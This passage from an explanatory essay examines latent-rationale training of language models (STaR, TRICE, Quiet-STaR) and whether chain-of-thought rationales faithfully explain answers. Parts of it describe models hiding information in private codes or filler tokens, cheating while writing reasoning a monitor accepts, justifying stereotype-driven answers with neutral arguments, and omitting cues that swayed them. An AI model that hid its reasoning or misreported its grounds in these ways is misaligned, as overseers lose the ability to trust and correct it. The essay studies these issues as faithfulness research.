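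Their remedy adds randomness to the search and spreads the weight more evenly over successful programs. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning and marginal-likelihood training in a direct comparison. When 1,600 programs succeed, though, even equal weights would give the correct one only a tiny share. Training on other examples probably helps the correct program stand out, because a program that looks for a yellow hat works in every scene with a man in a yellow hat, while one that looks for a red shirt works only when he is also wearing one.

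Pasupat and Liang used this difference as a test. They shuffled the contents of each table's columns and ran the successful programs on the altered tables. In one altered table, the last first-place finish was in China but the first-place finish with the longest time was in Germany, so the correct program and the first spurious one gave different answers. Crowdworkers supplied the right answers for five altered tables per question.

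The test eliminated 92.1% of spurious programs on questions where the workers' answers did not rule out the correct ones. But because of mistakes and differing interpretations, it eliminated every program for 11.3% of questions, and the correct programs for 9%. When Pasupat and Liang allowed a program to disagree with the workers on one table, the test eliminated every program for only 3% of questions, but it eliminated only 78% of the spurious programs.

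Later methods look for consistency without collecting new answers. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) encourages a parser to give related sentences consistent programs. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) takes a majority vote over programs' execution results and discards programs whose results differ too much from the outcome of the vote.

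A vote can find correct programs even when most programs are spurious, if the spurious ones are wrong in many different ways. Pasupat and Liang's 25,000 programs fell into about 1,200 groups, with all the programs in a group giving identical results on the altered tables. The average group had about 20 programs, while the correct group had about 3,000.

These tests are harder to apply to written rationales. A program has a fixed meaning and can be run on a new table, but an argument about one pear can't be tested on the next question. The model that reads the argument can also reach the right answer despite a mistake in it. But a pretrained language model already writes mostly sensible text, whereas Guu and colleagues' parser had to learn its programming language from the task itself. Spurious rationales should therefore make up a smaller share of successes than spurious programs did, though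 they should be harder to detect.

### What people found in STaR's rationales

Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified a correct answer. Each worker saw 10 of 50 CommonsenseQA questions, each with three rationales: one from GPT-J with a few-shot prompt, one from GPT-J after STaR training without rationalisation, and one written by a human. Workers were 30% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the few-shot one than the reverse (p = .039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one.

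The evidence of improvement over few-shot prompting is weak. Twenty workers each ranked rationales for ten questions, giving 200 comparisons, and a 30% difference corresponds to a split of 113 to 87. The reported p-value matches a one-sided binomial test on those numbers, and a two-sided test would give about .08. Both tests treat a worker's ten rankings as independent. The sample also contains only questions that both models answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how well STaR's model reasoned about the questions it had newly learned to solve.

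The human rationales set a low standard. One rationale for the answer "cave" was that rivers flow through valleys, and one for "forgetting" was "health complications". Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that STaR writes rationales as well as people do.

The published list of rationales suggests one reason for the workers' preference. About a dozen of the few-shot rationales restate the question and then name the answer without giving a reason, while only one of STaR's does this. STaR's rationales look more complete, but the reasons they add are not always good. For example, the reason given in a question about ships in a storm when the sun comes out is that the sun is a source of energy.

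Training also seems to have spread a phrase to questions it does not fit. At least seven of STaR's 50 rationales begin with the claim that the answer must be a feeling that would cause something, compared with two of the few-shot ones. The phrase comes from a worked example in the prompt about why someone would want a divorce. It also appears in STaR's rationales for a question about the opposite of remembering and one about what happens after someone overeats at breakfast. The rationale for the breakfast question is that a person who feels full is likely to stop eating, and it leads to the correct answer, "full stomach". But it treats fullness as the cause of overeating instead of the result, even though feeling full would make overeating less likely.

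Zelikman and colleagues also list errors they found behind correct answers during their experiments:

- **Begging the question.** A singer catches his foot on a wire and has a small what? The rationale starts by requiring something that would make him stumble, and concludes "stumble".
- **Red herrings.** A squirrel runs home, and the question is what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The rationale points out that squirrels are not small dogs, and concludes "tree".
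- **No argument.** Asked where else one can gain knowledge, the model restates the question and answers "meeting".

They describe the last pattern as rare but give no rates. All three examples are fluent and use words from the question, so the faults are easy to miss unless a reader checks whether the rationale supports the answer.

The filter catches more faulty rationales in mathematics. In STaR's addition task, a mistake in the working was extremely likely to produce a wrong sum. On GSM8K, however, a flawed solution could still reach the right answer by accident. Zelikman and colleagues found that this had typically happened when the model used far fewer calculations than the human solution.

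A short solution can also be better than the human reference. In one problem, there are 180 bottles of cider, beer and mixed drinks, and half of each type goes to the first house. The reference counts each type separately, while STaR's model divides 180 by 2. The number of steps can therefore help identify solutions worth checking, but they still have to be read to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

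Phan and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of TRICE's rationales, but they report that right answers reached for wrong reasons did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They suggest that their stronger starting model wrote good rationales more often than GPT-J did. This fits the calculation above, in which starting with a larger share of sound rationales leaves fewer unsound ones after filtering. But a model can improve on most tasks even if a sizeable minority of its rationales remain invalid.

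### Drift away from readable text

The pretrained model gives rationales some protection against becoming unreadable. Let G be any set of rationales, such as all those in garbled language. Because no answer likelihood exceeds 1, Bayes' rule limits how common they can be under the posterior:

$$p(z \in G \mid x, y) \;\le\; \frac{p(z \in G \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Posterior rationales can be garbled more often when the question is hard. If the model garbles one rationale in 1,000 and solves a question half the time, at most one posterior rationale in 500 is garbled. If it solves the question only 1% of the time, the limit rises to one in ten.

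Repeated training can go well beyond this limit. If the answer likelihoods stay fixed, t exact rounds of EM starting from the original model p₀ give each rationale a probability proportional to

$$p_0(z \mid x)\;p(y \mid x, z)^{t}$$

Suppose a garbled rationale gives the correct answer a likelihood of 0.99 and a readable one gives it 0.95. One round of training raises the garbled rationale's relative probability by only 4%, but a hundred rounds raise it about sixtyfold.

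When the reward is 0 or 1 for the final answer in the rationale, every successful rationale has the same likelihood, so further exact rounds leave their relative probabilities unchanged. The reward favours neither garbled text that predicts the answer slightly better nor readable text. With a limited number of samples, an odd style can spread by chance. If one round happens to keep more rationales that switch languages, the next model will write more of them, and the reward does not reverse the change.

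Zelikman and colleagues found that rationales drifted away from the initial worked examples over successive rounds, and that keeping those examples in the prompt during sampling greatly reduced the drift. Drift is not necessarily harmful, since a model that departs from its examples may also escape their limitations. Keeping the examples can preserve their flaws as well as their strengths, as the misplaced phrase about feelings shows.

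Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7, as an alternative to rationalisation. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained by STaR without rationalisation. In arithmetic, the scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

They attribute this to random sampling, which produces many more correct answers after incorrect reasoning. Even in arithmetic, where a faulty scratchpad rarely gives the right sum, repeated attempts make a fluke more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a fluke, ten attempts have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. When the model cannot yet solve the problem properly, the filter keeps only rationales that reached the right answer by fluke.

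Stronger models appear to tolerate random sampling much better. Phan and colleagues generally sampled at temperature 1, and ReST-EM drew dozens of random solutions per problem, yet both methods improved accuracy. These results suggest that GPT-J's weakness contributed as much as the temperature to the collapse of STaR's scratchpads, though neither result shows that the rationales stayed as readable as before.

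Training can also keep the model close to its starting point. STaR and ReST-EM both start each round of fine-tuning from the original model. However, the new training data still comes from the latest model, so a changed style can persist from one round to the next.

LaTRO instead subtracts a penalty, with coefficient β, for drifting from the original model. If the answer likelihoods are fixed, the best policy under its reward is proportional to

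$$p_0(z \mid x)\;p(y \mid x, z)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the distribution that 1/β rounds of EM would produce. With β = 0.05, the garbled rationale's advantage stops growing at a factor of about 2.3, however long training continues. The penalty offers little protection against the argument from corks, because a pretrained model may already assign fairly high probability to fluent but invalid arguments.

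### What thoughts in ordinary text look like

Quiet-STaR does not directly reward readable thoughts. *Quiet-STaR* argues that they are still likely to be at least partly understandable because the model that writes them was pretrained on human language. It gives two examples of thoughts that helped the model predict text from OpenWebMath.

The first comes from a page about magnesium nitride, in a sentence about how the compound "can be formed by heating the metal". After "can be", the model wrote a thought about "the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride", which broke off after "Mg + N₂ →". *Quiet-STaR* explains the benefit as recalling that the reaction starts with magnesium, which makes heating the metal easier to predict. But the thought does not mention heating, and some of the benefit may have come from the wording, because the thought contains "forms" and the next word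 on the page is "formed". The thought is on topic and mostly readable, but it is a fragment with no argument to assess.

In the second example, the model's thought is close to a paraphrase of the text it predicts. A page about proving that two sets are equal reads that the first part "tends to", and the thought continues "in some sense - to be the more difficult". The page then calls that part the "trickiest for students". The thought is fluent and on topic, but it has no steps, so there is hardly anything to judge as valid or invalid. A reward for predicting text can favour a good paraphrase of the next few words over an explanation of them.

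Both examples were chosen because they helped, so they do not show what a typical thought looks like. *Quiet-STaR* also reports that thoughts seemed more coherent when the reward covered more future tokens, even though accuracy stopped improving beyond two tokens. One possible reason is that a thought can help predict a single word by echoing a related one, but needs more content to help predict a longer passage. The better coherence is only an impression from reading the thoughts, but if it is real, choosing the number of tokens by accuracy alone would miss a gain in readability.

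Training on hidden thoughts may also have made the model's visible solutions more orderly. *Quiet-STaR* shows five solutions from each of three models to a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Mistral 7B reached the correct answer, $18, in one of its five solutions before training, and again in one of five after training on OpenWebMath without thoughts. The Quiet-STaR model reached it in four, mostly in short, clear steps. Its other solution repeated one line until it stopped without an answer.

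One of the four solutions that reach the correct answer contradicts itself. It adds 3, 4 and 16 to get 23 and has Janet selling all 16 eggs, then calculates that she sells nine and answers $18. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this solution along with the three clean ones. The comparison covers only one problem, so it cannot show how common such contradictions are.

### Checking the steps

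Process-based supervision judges the reasoning itself as well as the answer. According to *Quiet-STaR*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) showed that filtering out incorrect reasoning helps further, and Poesia and colleagues (2023) explored restricting a model's intermediate mathematical statements to valid ones. Such checks are practical when a program can generate or verify the steps, as it can for addition. CommonsenseQA has no standard set of correct steps, so Zelikman and colleagues had to judge the rationales by reading them.

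An imperfect check can still help considerably. One that passes 90% of sound rationales and 30% of unsound ones triples the odds that a remaining rationale is sound. In the earlier case with s = 0.5 and two options, adding this check to the answer filter would reduce the share of unsound rationales from 33% to 14%. This assumes that the check works as well on unsound rationales with right answers as on those with wrong ones, which may not be true of a verifier like V-STaR's.

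Repeated training can also weaken the check. Unsound rationales that pass it enter the training data, so the next model makes more of the errors the check misses. If the pass rate for unsound rationales rose from 30% to 60%, the check would improve the odds that an accepted rationale is sound by a factor of only 1.5. To keep the check effective, people would have to reread samples of the accepted rationales as training continues.

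## Why a rationale can raise answer likelihood without explaining the answer

A rationale can be a good argument for an answer, with every step valid, and still give a false account of how the model reached that answer.

### What faithfulness requires

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. If a second model learns from human explanations to explain the first model's decisions, its explanations will probably be plausible, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

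Readers can't tell from a rationale alone whether it is faithful, because they don't know how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgements of quality from tests of faithfulness. The crowdworkers who preferred STaR's rationales to few-shot ones were judging plausibility.

A rationale can be helpful without explaining the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. People who trust the more sensible-looking highlights make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Similarly, in latent-variable training, the model reads the rationale before answering, and its improved accuracy is evidence only that the text is useful.

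A rationale can be faithful but unhelpful. Suppose a model answers that a pear would sink in water because it has incorrectly learned that pears are denser than water. A rationale that states this error accurately explains the answer, but training makes that rationale less probable because the rationale lowers the likelihood of the correct answer.

A rationale can also affect the answer without being faithful. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its rationale has an odd number of words and "no" when it has an even number. Deleting one word would reverse the answer even if the rationale's meaning stayed the same.

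### The argument from the objective

The case against treating answer likelihood as evidence of explanation has three premises:

1. The marginal likelihood depends on a rationale only through its prior, p(z | x), and its answer likelihood, p(y | x, z).
2. These two numbers can be the same whether or not the ordinary meaning of the text plays any part in the prediction.
3. Whether the rationale explains the prediction depends on what part its meaning plays.

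A high marginal likelihood therefore does not show that a model's rationales explain its answers, though many of the rationales may do so.

Premise 1 follows from the formula for p(y | x). The evidence lower bound adds the generator's probability q(z | x, y), which is another number assigned to the same text and gives no separate information about what the text means.

For premise 2, suppose two models write the three pear rationales with the same probabilities as before. One compares the densities stated in the text. The other has learned which answer usually follows certain opening words, such as "A pear is less". Both could give the correct answer the same likelihoods of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1, and so the same marginal likelihood of 0.39. But given a new rationale, such as "A pear is less sweet than a fig and denser than water", the model that compares densities would predict that the pear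 sinks, while the other would still predict that it floats.

Jacovi and Goldberg list, as one of the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, that models with identical behaviour must reason in the same way. The assumption covers behaviour on every possible input, while training covers only the rationales that come up for the training questions. Even on this assumption, the two models reason differently, because their outputs about the fig differ.

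Premise 3 has an exception. A model could compare the densities internally while reading the question, then accurately report that comparison without using the report to answer. The report would be faithful even though its meaning had no effect on the prediction. We still couldn't infer from a higher answer likelihood that the rationale explains the answer, because the two probabilities don't show whether such a report is accurate either.

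### Bare answers and private codes

The shortest helpful rationale for the pear question is "The answer is no". A model that reads this will almost certainly answer "no", so the answer's likelihood may be higher than the 0.95 it has after the sound argument.

Zelikman and colleagues print ten randomly sampled rationalisations, three of which only restate the question and name the answer. A related kind of rationale states that the answer has the required property without explaining why. Zelikman and colleagues call such rationales "perhaps useful to the model" but "opaque and unexplanatory".

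The answer depends strongly on a rationale that merely states it, such as "The answer is no", because changing "no" to "yes" in the rationale would change the answer too. But the rationale only moves the unexplained choice earlier in the text. If the correct answer is "no", and the model writes "The answer is no" 40% of the time, writes "The answer is yes" otherwise, and always copies what it wrote, the marginal likelihood of the correct answer is 0.4. It would be the same if the model answered directly with those probabilities. The rationale "The answer is no" is true, but it gives no reason for the answer.

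A rationale can also raise answer likelihood through a private code, which is harder to notice. Suppose a model starts its rationale with "The" when it is about to answer "no" and "A" when it is about to answer "yes", and its answer then depends only on that first word. Even if the rest of the rationale were a flawless argument about density, rewriting that argument would not change the answer, while swapping the first word would reverse it.

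If the original model used both openings equally often, adopting this code would add only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from that model, so a penalty on that divergence would barely discourage it. However, a code that carries only the final answer is no more useful than answering directly. The objective would favour a code over direct answers only if the code also stored intermediate results that the model needed later.

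The first-word code is a thought experiment, but there is evidence that training can lead a model to write text that doesn't reflect its intentions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that strong training against a monitor of the written reasoning can produce a model that cheats while writing text the monitor accepts. Training on answer likelihood alone doesn't penalise readable reasoning in that way, so it creates less incentive for a model to hide anything.

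### Filler that buys computation

A rationale can also help by letting the model do more computation before it answers. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of vectors of digits, the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every coordinate, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 vectors, models that answered immediately reached 66% accuracy, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near-random. Models that first produced a row of dots reached 100%.

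The dots help because a transformer computes internal states at every position, and these computations don't appear in the text. In the solution Pfau and colleagues had in mind, each dot's states hold the sum of one pair of vectors, the next layer checks whether adding a third vector gives zero, and the answer position checks whether any dot found a match.

When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on dots followed by answers, accuracy on lists of 14 vectors stayed at about 71%, the same as for immediate answers. The models learned to use the dots only when half of the training examples had written solutions whose steps could all run in parallel.

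Some large models can now use filler without any such training. Brauer and colleagues tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on small systems of equations. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. A later model, Kimi K2.5, could also write its own filler when told not to reason in words. It did so in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts 25 counting tokens raised accuracy from 28.7% to 45.8%.

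Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depended on the states computed at the dots. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the stored states at the dots from the first problem into the model's run on the second. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 6.4% of cases. The dots looked the same in both problems, so a reader of the text would have seen no reason for the change.

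Brauer and colleagues could still inspect the hidden computation by decoding candidate values from the internal states and having a language model interpret them. This recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values, but the tasks had clear intermediate values, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

Fluent prose can also act as filler. Pfau and colleagues mention placeholder Latin and a repetition of the question as possible substitutes for dots. The remark that pears ripen in autumn could therefore make the right answer more likely just by giving the model more positions to compute at. In that case, any connection a reader drew between autumn and floating would have played no part in the prediction.

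### A biased choice with an unbiased justification

Zelikman and colleagues describe a fourth way for rationales to mislead. A model could choose an answer immediately for a biased reason, then write an unbiased argument for it.

In one encouraging example that Zelikman and colleagues report, the model was asked where a woman should store her sunglasses. It wrote that the answer must be a place where sunglasses are stored, that sunglasses are stored in purses, and that the answer is therefore a purse. The researchers note that the model appears to disregard gender in its explanation. But a model that chose "purse" because of the word "woman" could have written the same text. Asking the same question about a man would help show whether that word influenced the answer.

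Keeping only the rationales that lead to correct answers doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a stereotype points to the correct answer on 70% of a dataset's questions. A model that follows the stereotype and writes neutral justifications will pass the filter as often as one that reasons well on 70% of the questions. The next model then trains on neutral justifications for answers chosen by stereotype. Zelikman and colleagues expect STaR to amplify any bias that is useful for solving the dataset. They expect rationalisation to make this worse, because the hint draws out biased answers that the model would not have reached without it.

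The neutral argument may still affect the answer, since the model may rely on the word "purses" once it has written it. Deleting the word could change the result. But the rationale doesn't explain why the model produced "purses".

### The direct path from question to answer

The answer likelihood p(y | x, z) is conditional on both the question x and the rationale z. A transformer can attend to both when it produces its answer, so information can go from the question to the answer without passing through the rationale. If the model relies entirely on this direct path, it will give the same answer whatever the rationale contains.

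Variational autoencoders have a similar problem. These models encode data, such as an image, into a latent variable and train a decoder to reproduce the data from it. Alemi, Poole and colleagues point out in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) that a powerful decoder can reach a high marginal likelihood while ignoring the latent variable. This is because the marginal likelihood measures only how well the model predicts the data, not how much the latent variable contributed.

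Maximizing the ELBO means minimizing the sum of two terms, the distortion and the rate. The distortion is the negative expected log answer likelihood, and the rate is the KL penalty.

Suppose 70% of authors continue a passage with "float" and 30% with "sink". One model writes a thought that names the next word, choosing "float" 70% of the time, and then copies it. Another writes a thought, ignores it, and predicts the two words directly with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With the best possible generator for each model, the average costs in nats are:

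| Model | Distortion | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the word in its thought | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ignores its thought | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

The ELBO is the same for both, so it gives training no reason to prefer the model that uses its thoughts.

Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data generated from a two-valued latent variable that carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. A model trained on the ELBO reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its latent variable had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same kind of model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the two original groups. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

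Setting a target rate would not solve the problem for questions with one correct answer. A perfect model answers "no" to the pear question after every rationale it writes, so the rationale adds no information about the answer beyond the question itself. This is true whether the model worked out the answer in the rationale or answered directly from the question. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter has to change the rationale and see whether the answer changes, or prevent the model from using the question directly when it answers.

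*Quiet-STaR* includes a mixing head designed to let the model's prediction bypass the thought, and even the prediction made after a thought can use the original text.

TRICE appears to close the path. Phan and colleagues make the answer a function of how the rationale ends, so p(y | x, z) no longer depends on the question once the rationale is complete. But the model still sees the question while it writes the last line. If s stands for the earlier steps and a for the last line, then

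$$p(z \mid x) = p(s \mid x)\;p(a \mid x, s)$$

The second factor still includes x, so the model can write a correct last line without using the steps before it. The direct path has moved from the answer likelihood into the prior. The string check accepts any steps followed by the right last line, and training then makes those steps more probable too. The pasted answers in Phan and colleagues' wake-sleep experiments were an extreme case, written by a guide that could see the correct answer.

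### Ordinary meaning as the easiest code

None of this makes unfaithful rationales likely. A pretrained model has already learned that conclusions tend to agree with the statements before them. If it writes in its rationale that a pear is less dense than water, it can easily predict the answer from the ordinary meaning of those words.

To develop a private code, the model must learn to write "The" before one answer and "A" before the other, and at the same time learn to read the difference. At the start of training, the opening word has no effect on the answer, so neither opening earns more reward. A small accidental correlation could still grow into a code, but the ordinary meaning of words already helps predict the answer at the first step. This suggests that training is more likely to produce rationales that rely on ordinary meaning, though it doesn't change what we can conclude from a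 given answer likelihood.

Brauer and colleagues' measurements give this some support. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solutions to systems of equations, each intermediate value became readable in the model's internal states just before the model wrote it. When dots replaced the written solution, the same values were spread across the dots. We would expect the written and internal values to match if the model was doing the calculation it described. But a model has to represent a number to write it, so the match doesn't show that later steps used the written values.

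The reply is strongest against private codes and much weaker against the other three cases. A bare answer already has its ordinary meaning. Large pretrained models can use filler without learning a new code. Pretraining text contains many arguments that people wrote to defend conclusions they had already reached, so a model may just as readily justify an answer it has already chosen.

### Computation that has to pass through the text

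A model can solve some problems only by using what it writes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers below it. Adding dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent calculations. Writing a word removes this limit because the result from the top layer is fed back into the bottom layer, and the model can build on it.

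If someone rearranges five cups many times, into any order each time, a model has to combine all the rearrangements to say where each cup ends up. Pfau and colleagues explain that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed depth and a number of components that grows polynomially with the input. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit larger but no deeper, so the model stays in TC⁰. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, combining rearrangements of five or more objects lies outside TC⁰. A model can solve this problem if it writes enough steps.

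A model that reliably tracks the cups through sequences of any length must therefore use its text as memory. Pfau and colleagues' experiments on 3SUM fit this account. When they trained models on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, the models failed to transfer that reasoning to dots in eight of nine runs. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning, unless they get significant help.

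This shows that the text carries the necessary information, but not that the information is readable. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so the model could record the current order by choosing among 120 ordinary-looking phrases. A plain list of cups is much more likely, given the argument from pretraining, so the two replies are stronger together.

The theory also applies only to problems that can grow without limit. A model with dozens of layers may be able to track a few rearrangements internally, without relying on the steps it writes. Most CommonsenseQA questions seem to need very few dependent steps, so the limit on depth gives little reason to believe that rationales for them explain the model's answers.

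### Better accuracy than direct answers

Zelikman and colleagues reply that STaR reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning on answers alone. They also cite control experiments by Wei and colleagues. If the model had always settled on its answer before writing the rationale, and the writing never changed it, it is hard to see why writing the rationale first would improve accuracy.

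This is good evidence that rationales help overall, but it doesn't show much about whether the model needed its rationale for any particular answer. If STaR's model solved every question that the directly trained model solved, those questions would make up 83% of the STaR model's correct answers, and it might have been able to answer all of them without a rationale. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to evaluate how faithful the rationale for any particular answer is.

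The two models were also trained differently, and learning to produce rationales could improve a model's direct answers too. The results of Fast Quiet-STaR suggest this, since its final stage removed the thoughts and kept most of the gain. The gap in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much the finished model relies on its rationales.

The gap also doesn't always appear. Phan and colleagues found that STaR did worse than direct tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, and they suggest that it overfitted to a small set of rationales. In that case, the gap can't be used as evidence that the rationales were faithful, though its absence doesn't show that they were unfaithful.

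Wei and colleagues' control, which replaces the rationale with dots, helps separate the effect of the words from the effect of extra computation. But its result applies only to the model and task tested; DeepSeek V3, for example, does improve with filler. Even when words work better than dots, they may have helped by stating the answer early or by carrying forward a biased choice.

### What the developers concede

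The developers of these methods do not claim to have shown that the rationales are faithful. Zelikman and colleagues write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that rationales reflect the model's internal processing, and regard this as a general problem with language models. Phan and colleagues hope that rationales will help careful users judge whether to trust an answer, but warn that many users may treat the mere existence of a rationale as evidence that the answer is true.

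The ethics statement in *Quiet-STaR* says it is impossible to know whether the reasoning a model expresses accurately represents its internal processing. It adds that nothing in the method prevents harmful or biased reasoning if that reasoning is useful to the model, and that it is unclear how people should use the rationales, other than to improve the model's predictions.

Experiments could provide evidence about whether a model's rationale matches the calculations behind its answer. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate values from internal states and showed that changing those states could change the answer. Similar measurements could reveal a mismatch between the rationale and the calculations, at least on simple tasks.

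Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is an unrealistic standard, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. By that standard, a written record of many cup rearrangements deserves more trust than an argument for storing sunglasses in a purse, because the model probably needs the record to find the answer but may have chosen the purse before writing the argument.

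## Testing and enforcing the dependence of answers on rationales

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its rationale by changing the rationale and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also plant a cue in the question and check whether the rationale mentions it. A stricter approach is to hide the question, so the model has to answer from the rationale alone.

### Changing the rationale

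In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four ways to alter a rationale after the model has written it. They tested these on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model using eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 rationales per question.

One test cuts the rationale short and asks the model to answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues cut after each sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the one given after the full rationale. They plotted the match rate against the share of the rationale kept, and the score is the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the model gave the same answer at every cut, even with no rationale. Another test rewrites one sentence to contain a mistake, lets the model continue from there, and scores the answers the same way. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

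| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without rationale (%) | Accuracy with rationale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. A model's answers can depend on its rationales without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the rationales changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as they corrected.

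In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered text, even though the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If a mistake was inserted into the rationale, the model may have read it, noticed the mistake and corrected it. If the rationale was cut, the model may have worked out the answer directly from the question, even though it would have used the missing text had it been there.

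*LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of a cut as a change in answer likelihood. For a rationale with steps z₁ to zₙ, the score for step i is

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) - \log p(y \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})$$

For the first step, this is the improvement over answering without a rationale. RLP rewards thoughts in ordinary text using the same kind of difference. If a model trained on that reward scores well on this test, the result mostly confirms that training worked and adds little independent evidence of faithfulness.

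In the paraphrasing test, another model rewords the start of the rationale without seeing the question, and the original model finishes the rationale. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, so the exact wording probably carried no hidden information that the model needed. Paraphrasing would not remove hidden information encoded in the choice or order of facts.

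The last test replaces the rationale with dots. Accuracy was no higher than when the model answered immediately, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of rationales for this model. DeepSeek V3 has more recently shown gains from filler, so each new model needs to be tested separately.

The table below shows how we expect these tests to affect the answer for the suspicious kinds of rationale discussed earlier, when the model cannot easily recover the answer by other means.

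| Rationale | Cut off the end | Insert a mistake | Reword it | Replace it with dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument that the model relies on | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Bare statement of the answer | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Code in the first word | Same | Same | Often changes | Often changes |
| Text that only provides extra computation | May change | Same | Same | Same |
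| Argument for an answer already chosen | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The first two rows are identical. The rationale "The answer is no" passes every test of dependence as well as a sound argument from density does, so a check on the rationale's content is needed as well.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the content with the dependence directly. They map which earlier steps logically support each later step, then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on anything else it has written. For a step Aᵢ with supporting steps σ(Aᵢ), the unexplained dependence is

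$$I\big(A_i;\; A_{<i} \setminus \sigma(A_i) \;\big|\; x,\, \sigma(A_i)\big)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the conclusion that a pear floats rests logically on its density, but the model's prediction of that conclusion also shifts with a remark about autumn, the shift counts as unfaithful. Across mathematical and multi-step question-answering tasks, this kind of unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. The measure has a blind spot, however. Everything in it is conditional on the question x, so an answer that the model takes straight from the question, ignoring the rationale, adds nothing to the score.

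Dependence on the rationale can also fall as models improve. On seven of the eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. Training that improves a model's direct answers could therefore make its answers depend less on its rationales, even if the rationales stay the same.

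### Planting a cue in the question

A cue test checks whether the rationale leaves out something that influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the rationales did not mention them.

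In the usual version, researchers ask a model each question with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the cue appears to have changed the answer, and count how many of those rationales acknowledge the cue's influence. As added safeguards, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the suggested answer.

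According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

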